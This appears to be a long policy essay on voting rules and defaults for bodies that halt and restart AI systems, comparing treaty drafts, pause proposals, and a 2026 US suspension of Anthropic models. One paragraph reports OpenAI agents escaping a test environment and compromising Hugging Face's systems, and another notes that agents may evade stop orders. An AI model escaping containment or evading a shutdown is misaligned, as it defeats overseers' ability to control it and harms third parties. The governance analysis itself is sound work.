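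A longer term also strengthens members that want to keep a listing in place between renewals. Under the old system, Latvia could protect a listing for at most six months before it needed France's vote again. Now, removing a name before September 2029 will take a new unanimous decision, which Latvia can block. France got one name off the list, or two counting Luxembourg's, but for three years it gave up its best means of removing another. If the 36-month term had begun in March 2026, Slovakia and France would have had no deadline to exploit in September.

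### What short terms are good for

Short terms make members look at a measure again. During the September review, the Council of the EU also removed three people who had died, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *EU Council extends sanctions over violations of Ukraine's territorial integrity*. An AI pause could go out of date much faster than a sanctions list. A developer might fix a flaw in a few weeks, but under a three-year pause, one member could keep the repaired system off for the rest of the term. Brazil's worry about long commitments in a fast-changing field therefore applies even more to AI pauses.

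Regular expiry also seems fairer to the people and firms affected. The EU can freeze a person's assets without a criminal conviction, so it matters greatly to that person that the governments regularly reconsider the evidence. Under the new term, a mistaken listing can last until 2029 unless the person wins in court or all the governments agree to correct it. A court case may take years. Usmanov has brought several in Europe, and in some of them his lawyers have contested media statements that served as grounds for the sanctions.

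However, the September removals are poor evidence that expiry leads to a fair review. The reported reasons were prisoners in Azerbaijan and a claim against Luxembourg, which had little to do with whether the two men belonged on the list. A listed person without a government to speak for him would have gained little from the same deadline. Regular review is also possible without expiry. A halt body could require its inspectors to report on every paused system each month while the pauses ran for a year. Members would see the new evidence, and none could end a pause by refusing to renew it. But one member could ignore a favourable report and keep a safe system paused until the year was over.

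Short terms can make the first agreement easier. A government that would never give up its digital duties permanently could accept two years without them. A state asked to stop its most valuable AI system might likewise agree to 90 days, knowing it can refuse the next 90. When a system has just done something alarming and nobody yet understands why, a 90-day pause may be worth more than a longer one that the body never adopts. The other members need to use those days well, because the state that agreed to stop may be in a strong position when they run out.

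### Renewal without a veto

A body can also keep the end date but require fewer votes to extend the pause. If three votes out of five are enough, a member that wants to restart its system needs two others to refuse the extension as well.

The EU reportedly took a step in this direction in December 2025, when it moved its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets from unanimous six-month renewals to a legal basis that requires only a qualified majority, generally 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the EU's population. After that, one government could no longer release the money just by withholding its vote. The list of people and organisations stayed under unanimity, which is why France could still bargain over Usmanov nine months later.

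The EU could make such a change only if its treaties already contained a legal basis with a lower voting threshold. A halt body would have no alternative to unanimity unless its members had written one into the founding text. If they tried to add one when a pause was about to end, the member that wanted to restart its system could veto the amendment too.

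## How proposals for AI halts assign the power to stop and resume

Researchers, campaigners and legislators have already drafted rules that a halt body could adopt. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a survey of research that might reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction, briefly discusses who could shut down a single AI system that serves several people or institutions, its "stakeholders". They need a way to shut the system down if they can no longer understand or instruct it. Critch and Krueger suggest that this might require full consensus among the stakeholders for some systems, while for others each stakeholder might have the power to order a shutdown alone.

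If five stakeholders had to agree unanimously to halt an AI system, any one of them could keep it running, but if each had the power to halt it alone, one worried stakeholder could stop it against the wishes of the other four.

Critch and Krueger do not discuss how many stakeholders must agree to restart the system, which also affects how long a shutdown can last. If any stakeholder can order a restart, a shutdown lasts only until someone who disagrees with it turns the system back on. If all five must agree to a restart, a shutdown that one stakeholder ordered can last for years.

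A halt body has unequal thresholds if it requires different numbers of votes for halting and for resuming. Call these numbers *h* and *r*, and suppose that all *n* members vote and *w* of them want the system off. Then

a running system halts if *w* ≥ *h*, and a paused system resumes if *n* − *w* ≥ *r*.

If a body of *n* members needs *h* votes to halt a system and *r* votes to resume it, every possible vote gives one definite result when *h* + *r* = *n* + 1, whether the system is on or off. In a body of five, this holds when halting takes one vote and resuming takes five, when they take two and four, and when each takes three, which is simple majority rule. When the sum is higher, some votes leave the system in its current state. If both motions need five votes, every split vote does this. When the sum is lower, both motions can pass without any member changing sides. If each motion needs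 only one vote, a body split 4 to 1 could halt and resume the system repeatedly.

If any one of five parties can halt a system and all five must agree to resume it, the outcome doesn't depend on whether the system is currently running. The rule still favours halting, because the system is off whenever anyone wants it off. Some software already works this way. Critch and Krueger mention programs that run only after several users enter their passwords, so any of them can keep the program off by refusing. They also imagine two institutes, each worried about the risks the other might take, that give each other some control over their systems.

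Critch and Krueger also see dangers in giving everyone a switch. Stakeholders who doubt that the system is working properly might shut it down so often that it becomes useless. Suppose each of five stakeholders has an unfounded alarm in 2 percent of weeks, independently of the others. If any of them can order a shutdown, the system stops in nearly one week in ten. Someone could also threaten to shut down a system that society depends on. Critch and Krueger would give the switch only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and would make it possible to take it away from one that abused it. Taking it away would also need a voting rule, and if that rule required unanimity, the institution accused of abuse could block the decision.

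### A training limit under two vetoes

A much more detailed set of rules comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks building superintelligence with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026) defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using safe current AI systems.

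The agreement controls training mainly by its size, measured in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. The full draft text, which MIRI published in November 2025 with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets three bands for new models:

- Up to 10²² operations, anyone may train without approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must report the run in advance and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the facility.
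- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Under these limits, nobody could legally train another model with that much computation, so the default is that large training runs do not happen.

An Executive Council governs the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members. New policies and other "proactive" decisions require consensus and fail without it. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes this as unanimous consensus. The draft does not define "consensus", so it is unclear whether a member could block a decision by not attending the meeting. A technical body under a Director-General does the daily work, and any Council member can veto that body's decisions.

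Unanimity and majority rule are the same while the Council has two members, because a majority of two is two, but they would differ if it grew. Scher and colleagues expect the Council might admit other states with significant power over AI development, but they want few parties to have a say in changes so that the coalition can respond quickly.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can also immediately change the training limits, the size of the computer clusters that the coalition monitors, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

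### One state refuses to confirm a tighter limit

Suppose the Director-General learns of a new training method that makes models dangerous at 3 × 10²³ operations. On 1 March, she lowers the legal limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³, effective that day. When the 30 days are up, China votes to keep the lower limit but the United States refuses, so the limit returns to 10²⁴.

An American company that wants to train a model at 3 × 10²³ operations is now under the limit, but a run of that size still needs written approval from both inspectors, and the Chinese inspector can withhold it. The United States has removed the general ban by refusing to confirm the lower limit, but China can still refuse each run individually. The draft does not restrict the grounds for refusal, so the United States could respond by refusing Chinese runs.

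It is less clear what happens to a training run that both inspectors approved in February and that had to stop on 1 March. If it can continue when the lower limit lapses, the United States has allowed it to resume by doing nothing. If it needs fresh approval, China can block it. The draft's article on training does not settle this, and a founding text would need to.

It is also unclear whether the emergency limit would last the full 30 days. The draft gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and sets no waiting period before a member can use it. If the veto applies to emergency changes from the start, the United States could cancel the new limit on 2 March. MIRI's *Summary* describes emergency changes as lasting "up to thirty days", which fits either reading.

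The same problem affects pauses of individual runs. If monitoring reveals worrying behaviour, the technical body can pause a run until it considers the run safe. Read literally, the general veto lets either state block both the pause and the later decision that the run is safe. The state hosting the run could cancel the pause, much as losing states once blocked trade rulings against themselves, and the other state could stop the run from resuming.

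A state that loses in this way can still act outside the Council. If it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, the agreement authorises it to restrict trade, freeze assets and, as a last resort, take targeted cyber or military action. The Council reviews any use of force, but presumably it can reach a finding only if both members agree.

### One state refuses to loosen the limit

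Suppose that several years later, researchers have found a way to make larger models safe. The technical body proposes raising the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. The United States agrees and China refuses, so the limit stays at 10²⁴. Unlike the emergency change, this limit has no end date, so China can keep it in place indefinitely.

The emergency power is unlikely to help the United States. It can be used to loosen or tighten a limit, but only when inaction poses a security risk, which will usually be a reason to tighten it. The technical body may make exceptions, even above the limit, for work such as medical technology or safety testing, but China can veto those too. MIRI's *Summary* adds that amendments also need consensus, and that a conference reviews the agreement every three years.

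The United States could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year, the coalition may act to ensure that the United States doesn't keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the United States has to cooperate. Leaving is therefore not meant to be a quick way to restart large training runs.

In both cases one refusal returns the limit to 10²⁴, the number in the original text. Tightening and loosening the limit require the same voting threshold, and the refusal rule gives the original number an advantage over any change. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low number because they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

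But a fixed limit can become looser in practice without any vote. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given result falls to a third each year. After three years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that once took 2.7 × 10²⁵. A state that wanted more capable models could get them by refusing to tighten the limit. The agreement restricts research into more efficient training to slow this, and whether the default was a halt in practice would depend on how well those restrictions worked.

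The Director-General's post could also fall vacant. The Council appoints her by consensus for four years and can reappoint her once. The draft provides no other way to fill the post if the United States and China can't agree on a successor. A vacancy would leave the coalition without the only official who can tighten a limit before both states agree. The WTO lost its appeals tribunal through the same combination of fixed terms and appointments by consensus.

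### A council that can outvote one state

Two months before MIRI's draft, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for an international ban on superintelligence. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which they offer as an illustration, noting that they are not policymakers or experts in international law. Many of its clauses closely match MIRI's, including the 30-day limit on emergency changes, but the voting rules in *Article III* are very different.

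The book's Executive Council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat but no veto, and all the states in the treaty elect the other ten members, with one vote each. When the Director-General proposes a change, she must first seek consensus. If the members haven't reached it after 24 hours, they vote, and the change passes with a majority of those present and voting.

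This changes both earlier cases, because the other 14 members can confirm the tighter limit if only the United States refuses, and can loosen the limit if only China refuses. The existing limit is still the default, and an emergency change still lapses after 30 days without approval, but when all 15 members vote, keeping the default takes eight votes rather than one. A valid meeting needs only ten members, so six votes could pass a change if only ten attend.

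Holdouts could gain little by prolonging the talks, because the council would seek consensus for only a day. Members who refuse to compromise know that a vote will follow and that the others may not need their votes.

Appointing or recalling the Director-General takes a two-thirds majority, which is ten votes if all members take part. Six members could therefore keep the post empty, whereas a single member could do so under MIRI's draft.

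The book's rules would let other states impose a limit on American or Chinese companies even if the companies' own government voted against it. MIRI's draft avoids this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explains that powerful countries will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests, and that no agreement is viable without both the United States and China. The draft lets negotiators decide who else sits on the Council, so its unanimity rule could apply to more than two states.

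### Approval by an agency, with a veto for coalitions

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed an international agency that would have to approve large training runs and deployments of AI systems. If the agency does nothing, the system stays off. PauseAI (2025) added that the treaty-making process should be "impervious to vetoes by any single country", because negotiators might not have time for the usual delays.

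By April 2026 the proposal also let a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system after the treaty was in force, even if the system was safe (PauseAI, 2026). The coalition could also object to details, such as the system's instructions or the values its developers had given it.

The agency and the countries seem to face opposite defaults. A system can't be deployed until the agency approves it, but after approval, deployment goes ahead unless countries organise against it.

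The protection this offers depends on what "sufficiently large" means, and the clause gives no number. PauseAI wanted every UN member state to sign the treaty. If it took 65 of the 193 to block a deployment, the deployment could go ahead over the objections of 64. If it took only two, any government with one ally could block any deployment. The clause covers only deployment, so the countries would need some other power to withdraw a system that people were already using.

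### Bans that end when a condition is met

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions were met: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and strong support from the public. The statement has no voting rule. It appeared in October 2025 with signatories including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. It has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

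The ban continues by default until both conditions are met, but the wording does not specify who decides that they have been met. "Consensus" means wide agreement among scientists, and the word "broad" suggests that one dissenting scientist could not block it. Someone would still have to choose which scientists count, what to ask them and how many must agree. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperformed humans at every task. Some people would take the other 62 percent as a broad consensus that the risk is acceptable, while others would see the 38 percent as proof that no consensus exists.

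The statement is a single sentence meant to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, so it would be unfair to judge it as a treaty. Scher and colleagues offer their agreement as an example of how such a ban could work. Under it, governments decide when to relax the limits, and the consensus that matters is between the United States and China. Even if scientists agreed almost unanimously that larger training runs were safe, one government could still refuse to relax the limits.

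In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence and a separate pause on other advanced AI development. According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal agency was operating and had set rules for reviewing models. It would have no fixed end date and would not depend on a vote among several parties. But anyone able to delay the agency, for instance by withholding its funding, could prolong the pause without voting on it.

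The table compares these designs.

| Design | If nobody decides | Who can halt | Who can permit resumption | What expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown by full consensus | The system runs | All stakeholders together | Not specified | Nothing specified |
| Shutdown by any stakeholder | The system runs | Any one stakeholder | Not specified | Nothing specified |
| MIRI's agreement | Current limits stay; training above 10²⁴ stays banned | The Director-General for up to 30 days, then the US and China together; the technical body for single runs, subject to veto | The US and China together for a higher limit; the technical body for single runs, subject to veto | Emergency changes, after 30 days |
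| The book's treaty draft | Current limits stay | The Director-General for 30 days, then a majority of the Council | A majority of the Council, for a higher limit | Emergency changes, after 30 days |
| PauseAI's proposal | New systems stay off until the agency approves them | The agency by refusing approval, or a large enough coalition by vetoing deployment | The agency, unless such a coalition objects | Nothing specified |
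| *Statement on Superintelligence* | The ban continues | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nothing, until scientists and the public agree |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | The pause continues | Congress, by passing the bill | The new agency, by setting its rules | The pause, once the rules are in place |

Neither treaty draft sets different thresholds for raising and lowering the training limit. MIRI's draft comes close for individual runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, because both inspectors must approve a run before it starts, so either can block it. Once the run is under way, the draft specifies no effect if one inspector withdraws approval, and the technical body decides whether to stop the run.

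### Stopping a system that runs in many places

These designs specify who can order a halt, but an order may not reach every copy of a system. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) argues that existing law is poorly suited to AI agents, which act on their own through software tools, login credentials and cloud servers. Many companies may each control part of an agent, and stopping it at one point may leave it running elsewhere. The agent may also find a way around the stop.

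Who can halt an AI system can depend more on how it is distributed among companies than on the voting rule. Suppose an agent needs a model from one company, computing power from a second and credentials from a third. Any of the three can stop it by withdrawing its part. But if three companies each run a complete copy, halting the agent requires all three to act, even if the founding agreement lets any member order a halt. If each company independently has a 90 percent chance of stopping its copy in time, the chance that all three do so is 73 percent. With ten copies, it is 35 percent.

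An incident in July 2026 had some of these features. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke out of their restricted environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could defend its own systems without anyone's permission, but it had no control over the agents.

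Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt it. Authorities would also have emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have access to the evidence needed to justify such an order. An infrastructure order could help when there are ten copies to stop, since one authority could direct several operators at once.

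A power that everyone holds may still go unused. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts subway station in February 2026, when a man fell on an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, although the law let anyone present stop the escalator. The man died ten days later. If any member of a halt body can order a halt, each member might likewise wait for another to take responsibility. Stopping an escalator unnecessarily is also dangerous, because a sudden stop can injure riders.

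Perez also had two language models independently code about 1,400 reports of harm involving AI under fixed instructions. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, the analysis found that nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. The coding depends on what the reports mention and on the models' judgement, so the percentage is only a rough guide. Still, the pattern in what was missing suggests that giving a halt body legal authority would do less for AI agents than for other systems unless operators could also carry out its orders.

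Rules on restarting AI systems are even rarer than rules on stopping them. Perez found that seven of 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

### Who stopped and restarted Claude Fable 5

The clearest recent case of an outside authority halting a leading AI system began on 12 June 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had publicly released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The company gave Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

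According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 that afternoon to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

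The government pointed to a method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm, but it complied. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed some access to Mythos 5 to resume, writing that work with the company had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that he rescinded both bans on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. These included a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off.

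The Commerce Department ordered the suspension and later lifted it, while Anthropic extended it to American users and restarted the models. During those weeks, either of them could keep the models off, and foreign users could regain access only if both agreed. In a two-member body, this would mean one vote to halt and two to resume. The government has not published the order, so outsiders can't tell whether it had an end date. Foreign customers' governments had no vote on when access returned.

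The same month, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Perez notes that the request rested on voluntary agreements, so the government lacked the formal power it had claimed over Fable 5. Both companies objected to the government deciding case by case. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

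When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work in 2026, each company decided when to stop and when to restart. A company acting alone can stop as soon as it finds a problem, without persuading a rival or a foreign government, but nobody else can keep the pause in place once the company wants to end it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks on new capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to restart a system quietly. In Perez's view, however, the proposals do not settle the legal and practical conditions for stopping a system that is already running.

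## Which default an AI halt body should have

The members of a halt body may still disagree about whether a system is safe after weeks of tests and negotiation. The argument for a pause default, under which the system stays off unless they agree to run it, has five premises:

1. The members will sometimes fail to agree.
2. When they fail, the default decides what happens to the system.
3. After weighting each mistake by its probability, running a dangerous system costs more than pausing a safe one.
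4. The members can undo a mistaken pause, but often cannot undo the harm from a dangerous system.
5. The members can enforce the pause.

If all five hold, a halt body should keep a system off when its members disagree.

The first premise is easy to defend, since WTO members have failed more than 100 times to agree on refilling their appeals tribunal. The second holds if the founding text sets a default and the members follow it. Neither premise is a reason to require unanimity. A five-member body that decides by simple majority always reaches a decision when everyone votes, so its default hardly matters.

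### What each mistake costs

If five members each judge a system correctly with probability 0.9, independently of one another, and vote as they judge, then under unanimity they fail to make a correct change 41 percent of the time, because at least one of them is wrong. They make a wrong change only 0.001 percent of the time, because all five have to be wrong.

With a pause default, the common error keeps a safe system off and the rare one restarts a dangerous system. With a running default, the common error leaves a dangerous system on and the rare one halts a safe system. Let *r* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *D* the loss from running a dangerous system and *S* the loss from pausing a safe one. The expected cost of mistakes is

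pause default: 0.00001 × *rD* + 0.41 × (1 − *r*)*S*

running default: 0.41 × *rD* + 0.00001 × (1 − *r*)*S*

The pause default has the lower expected loss exactly when *rD* > (1 − *r*)*S*. *D* must be more than nine times *S* if one system in ten is dangerous, and more than 99 times *S* if one in 100 is. This condition doesn't depend on the members' accuracy, because both defaults produce the same two error rates and switching the default only changes which error has the higher rate.

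People who disagree about AI risk will disagree about both *r* and *D*. Systems that reach a halt vote are probably more dangerous than average, since somebody had a reason to raise the alarm, so *r* should be higher for them. The loss from a mistaken pause grows with its length. If running a dangerous system would cause a loss of 100 and each month of pausing a safe one causes a loss of 1, then at *r* = 0.1 the pause default has the lower expected loss only for pauses of up to 11 months. A body that usually restarts safe systems within weeks can justify a pause default much more easily than one that leaves them off for years.

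The third premise may therefore be true without justifying a unanimity rule. Simple majority makes each error 0.86 percent of the time. At *r* = 0.1, unanimity with a pause default does better than simple majority only if *D* is more than about 420 times *S*. At that ratio, requiring four votes to restart a system has a quarter of the expected loss of either rule. With these numbers, three votes is the best of the three thresholds if *D* is up to 81 times *S*, four is best between 81 and 6,561 times, and five is best above that.

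Requiring four votes works so well because a 4 to 1 vote is strong evidence of safety. One of the four votes for safety cancels the dissent, and each of the other three is nine times as likely if the system is safe than if it is dangerous. If a system had a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before the vote, it has about a 1 in 6,600 chance afterward, but a unanimity rule would still keep it off.

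### Shared mistakes and conflicting interests

Members who rely on the same evidence can all make the same mistake. Perez points out that AI developers usually know most about their own systems, design the tests and interpret the results. Suppose that half the time all five members follow a single report, which is right 90 percent of the time, and that the other half they judge independently, as before. Under unanimity, they then restart a dangerous system 5.0 percent of the time, compared with 0.001 percent if they always judge independently, and leave a safe one off 25 percent of the time. Under majority rule, each error happens 5.4 percent of the time.

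The ratio must still exceed about 420 for unanimity to beat majority rule, because in this example the two rules give different results only when the members judge separately. But the veto now prevents very few dangerous restarts. A second report from independent evaluators would probably help more than a stricter voting rule.

Members may also vote for reasons unrelated to safety. The table compares three thresholds for restarting a paused system. In the last two columns, one member always votes the same way and the other four judge honestly.

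| Votes needed to restart | Safe system stays off | Dangerous system restarts | Safe system stays off if one member always refuses | Dangerous system restarts if one member always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 100% | 0.01% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 34% | 0.37% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

Requiring all five votes to turn a system on protects very well against one reckless member, but it lets one obstructive member keep any system off. Requiring only four removes that veto, but a third of safe systems still stay off when one member is obstructive, because the other four must all judge correctly.

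With a running default, the developer's home state can prevent every halt, and it is the member most likely to misuse a veto. Rivals may misuse a pause default, but they have less reason to if the pause covers their own systems too. A pause default is therefore easier to defend for a general limit on all members than for a vote on one company's system.

### What waiting is worth

The fourth premise resembles an argument from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher developed the idea that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when one of the options is permanent. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates their model in its simplest form. An owner decides whether to develop a tract of land now. Development is permanent, but if she leaves the land alone,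 she can decide again later, after learning how much it is worth in each use.

Let *A* be the later benefit of preserving the land and *B* the later benefit of developing it, and write E for an average over everything she might learn. The option value is

E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

The first term is what she gets on average if she chooses after learning, and the second is what she gets if she chooses before. The difference is never negative, because after learning she can still make the choice she would have made before.

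The same calculation works for an AI developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them. Suppose that from next year onwards, publication is worth 10 if the model is safe and −50 if it is dangerous, and that *r* is 0.1. Publishing without further tests is worth 4 on average. If a year of tests would settle whether the model is safe, the developer could wait and publish only if it is, which is worth 9 on average. The option value is the difference, 5, so waiting is worthwhile if delaying publication by a year loses less than 5.

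Fisher explains that waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime, and that the information has value only if the choice is still open. A pause during which nobody tests the system or works on safety fails the first condition.

The option value that justifies a pause depends on the halt body being able to end it, and a unanimity rule can make that harder. Suppose the body must approve publication after a year of tests, and its five members each read the results correctly 90 percent of the time. If all five must agree, they approve a safe model only 59 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth 5.3 on average, only 1.3 more than publishing at once, even before counting the cost of the delay. If four votes are enough, waiting is worth 8.3. If unanimity is required and one member always refuses, waiting is worth nothing.

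A pause can also do permanent damage. A start-up whose only product is paused for a year may go out of business. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for instance when firms have invested in equipment with only one use. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, argues that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that delay often reduces the total benefit and sometimes misses the opportunity.

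Some pauses end well. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when they met at Asilomar, California, and broadly agreed on the conditions for resuming. Their pause came with a definite plan to meet and decide, unlike the embargo on Iraq, which lasted almost 13 years.

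Technical precautions can make a pause easier to reverse. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers to preserve a stopped model's weights and operating data. Perez found no other proposal or law with this requirement.

The asymmetry between running and pausing is also smaller for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can learn from its use and switch it off if something goes wrong. Running the model, like pausing it, then preserves much of the option value, unless the model does serious harm before anyone reacts.

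### When one member can act alone

A halt body could avoid slow negotiations by letting any member halt a system. But with the five members above, at least one would halt a safe system 41 percent of the time.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that several people can each take some action alone, and all of them want whatever is best for everyone. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is actually harmful and each person has a probability *p* of thinking otherwise, the probability that at least one of *N* people takes it is

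1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone goes ahead 16 percent of the time. With five people, somebody goes ahead 58 percent of the time. This happens even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

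The curse also applies to halting. Bostrom and colleagues show that if any one person can spoil an action, the problem is "formally equivalent", with the sign reversed, and the most pessimistic person decides. They cite the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, but had to stay because one giantess refused.

Unanimity leads to some version of the curse under either default. If the default is to keep running, the member most optimistic about the system can keep it on, and if the default is to pause, the most pessimistic member can keep it off. The curse is therefore an argument against unanimity, but it gives no reason to prefer one default over the other.

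The consequences may still differ. Bostrom and colleagues say that the curse is milder for actions that people can undo, although undoing them takes resources, and people may waste more by repeatedly reversing each other's actions. Publishing a model's weights, like releasing the rabbits, is hard to undo. A halt is much easier to undo, but only if the rules allow it. If one member can halt a system for a week, the most pessimistic member can delay the others by a week. If a restart also requires that member's consent, the member can extend the halt indefinitely.

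A conscientious member can reduce the problem by considering when her vote matters. If a restart needs five votes, her refusal changes the result only when the other four want to restart. In the example, the chance that the system is dangerous is then about one in 6,600, so she should refuse only if *D* is more than 6,561 times *S*. Bostrom and colleagues likewise calculate that people who can act alone should demand stronger evidence as their number grows. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse therefore does not affect every kind of agent.

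If everyone uses this remedy, the yes votes stop being evidence, a weakness that the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer identified in unanimous juries in 1998. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do the necessary calculations. A simpler remedy is a majority vote, which in their five-person simulation came close to the best possible result. It also reduces bias if the members' biases are at least partly independent.

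Some people object that lone dissenters have done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this case and quotes a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support deferring to the group. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They reply that successful dissent may be more memorable than failed dissent, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons.

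A halt body can allow a short halt so that a member who alone has discovered a dangerous flaw has time to show the others the evidence. She does not need the power to keep the system off after they have examined it and disagreed.

### Whether the pause would hold

A pause default does little good if a member secretly keeps developing its system. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies this problem using Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting research group. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both countries gain from the pause, but each has an incentive to advance in secret.

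Each country therefore needs enough time to detect the other's advance and respond. If that window shrinks, they need more monitoring to deter cheating, and there is a limit to what they will spend on it. The paper finds that cooperation can become unsustainable before the gap between the two countries closes. Cheaper monitoring or a faster response would help. Even if a founding text keeps systems off until 2040, one or both countries may lose their reason to comply before then.

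Hardware could enforce a pause more directly. Perez describes proposals for AI chips that work only while the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorisation. A data centre using them would stop unless someone acted to keep it going. If every renewal needed the votes of all five members, any one of them could shut down every data centre that used the chips by withholding their vote. Perez found no law in force that covers stopping AI systems at this level.

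*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges it is hard to predict how well its verification and enforcement measures would work, and suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures before the full agreement. That seems sensible, because the fifth premise is the least certain. States would learn whether they could detect violations before staking their security on a long pause.

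### The case for a running default

Someone can take the dangers of AI seriously and still think that systems should run when the members disagree, because mistaken pauses can also kill people. If a safe system would have helped doctors find cancers earlier or sped up a new drug, some patients will die because it was off, and restarting it later will not help them. Officials may underrate these deaths because nobody can identify the victims, whereas everyone can see an accident caused by a running system. If a body keeps 41 percent of safe systems off, the losses could be large even when each pause looks prudent.

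People who already use a system have more to lose than people who never had it. A hospital may have reorganised its staff around an AI system and be unable to change back quickly. Halting an AI agent partway through a task can leave payments made and records half changed. Perez adds that cutting the power may corrupt the logs investigators need to work out what happened. California's S.B. 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

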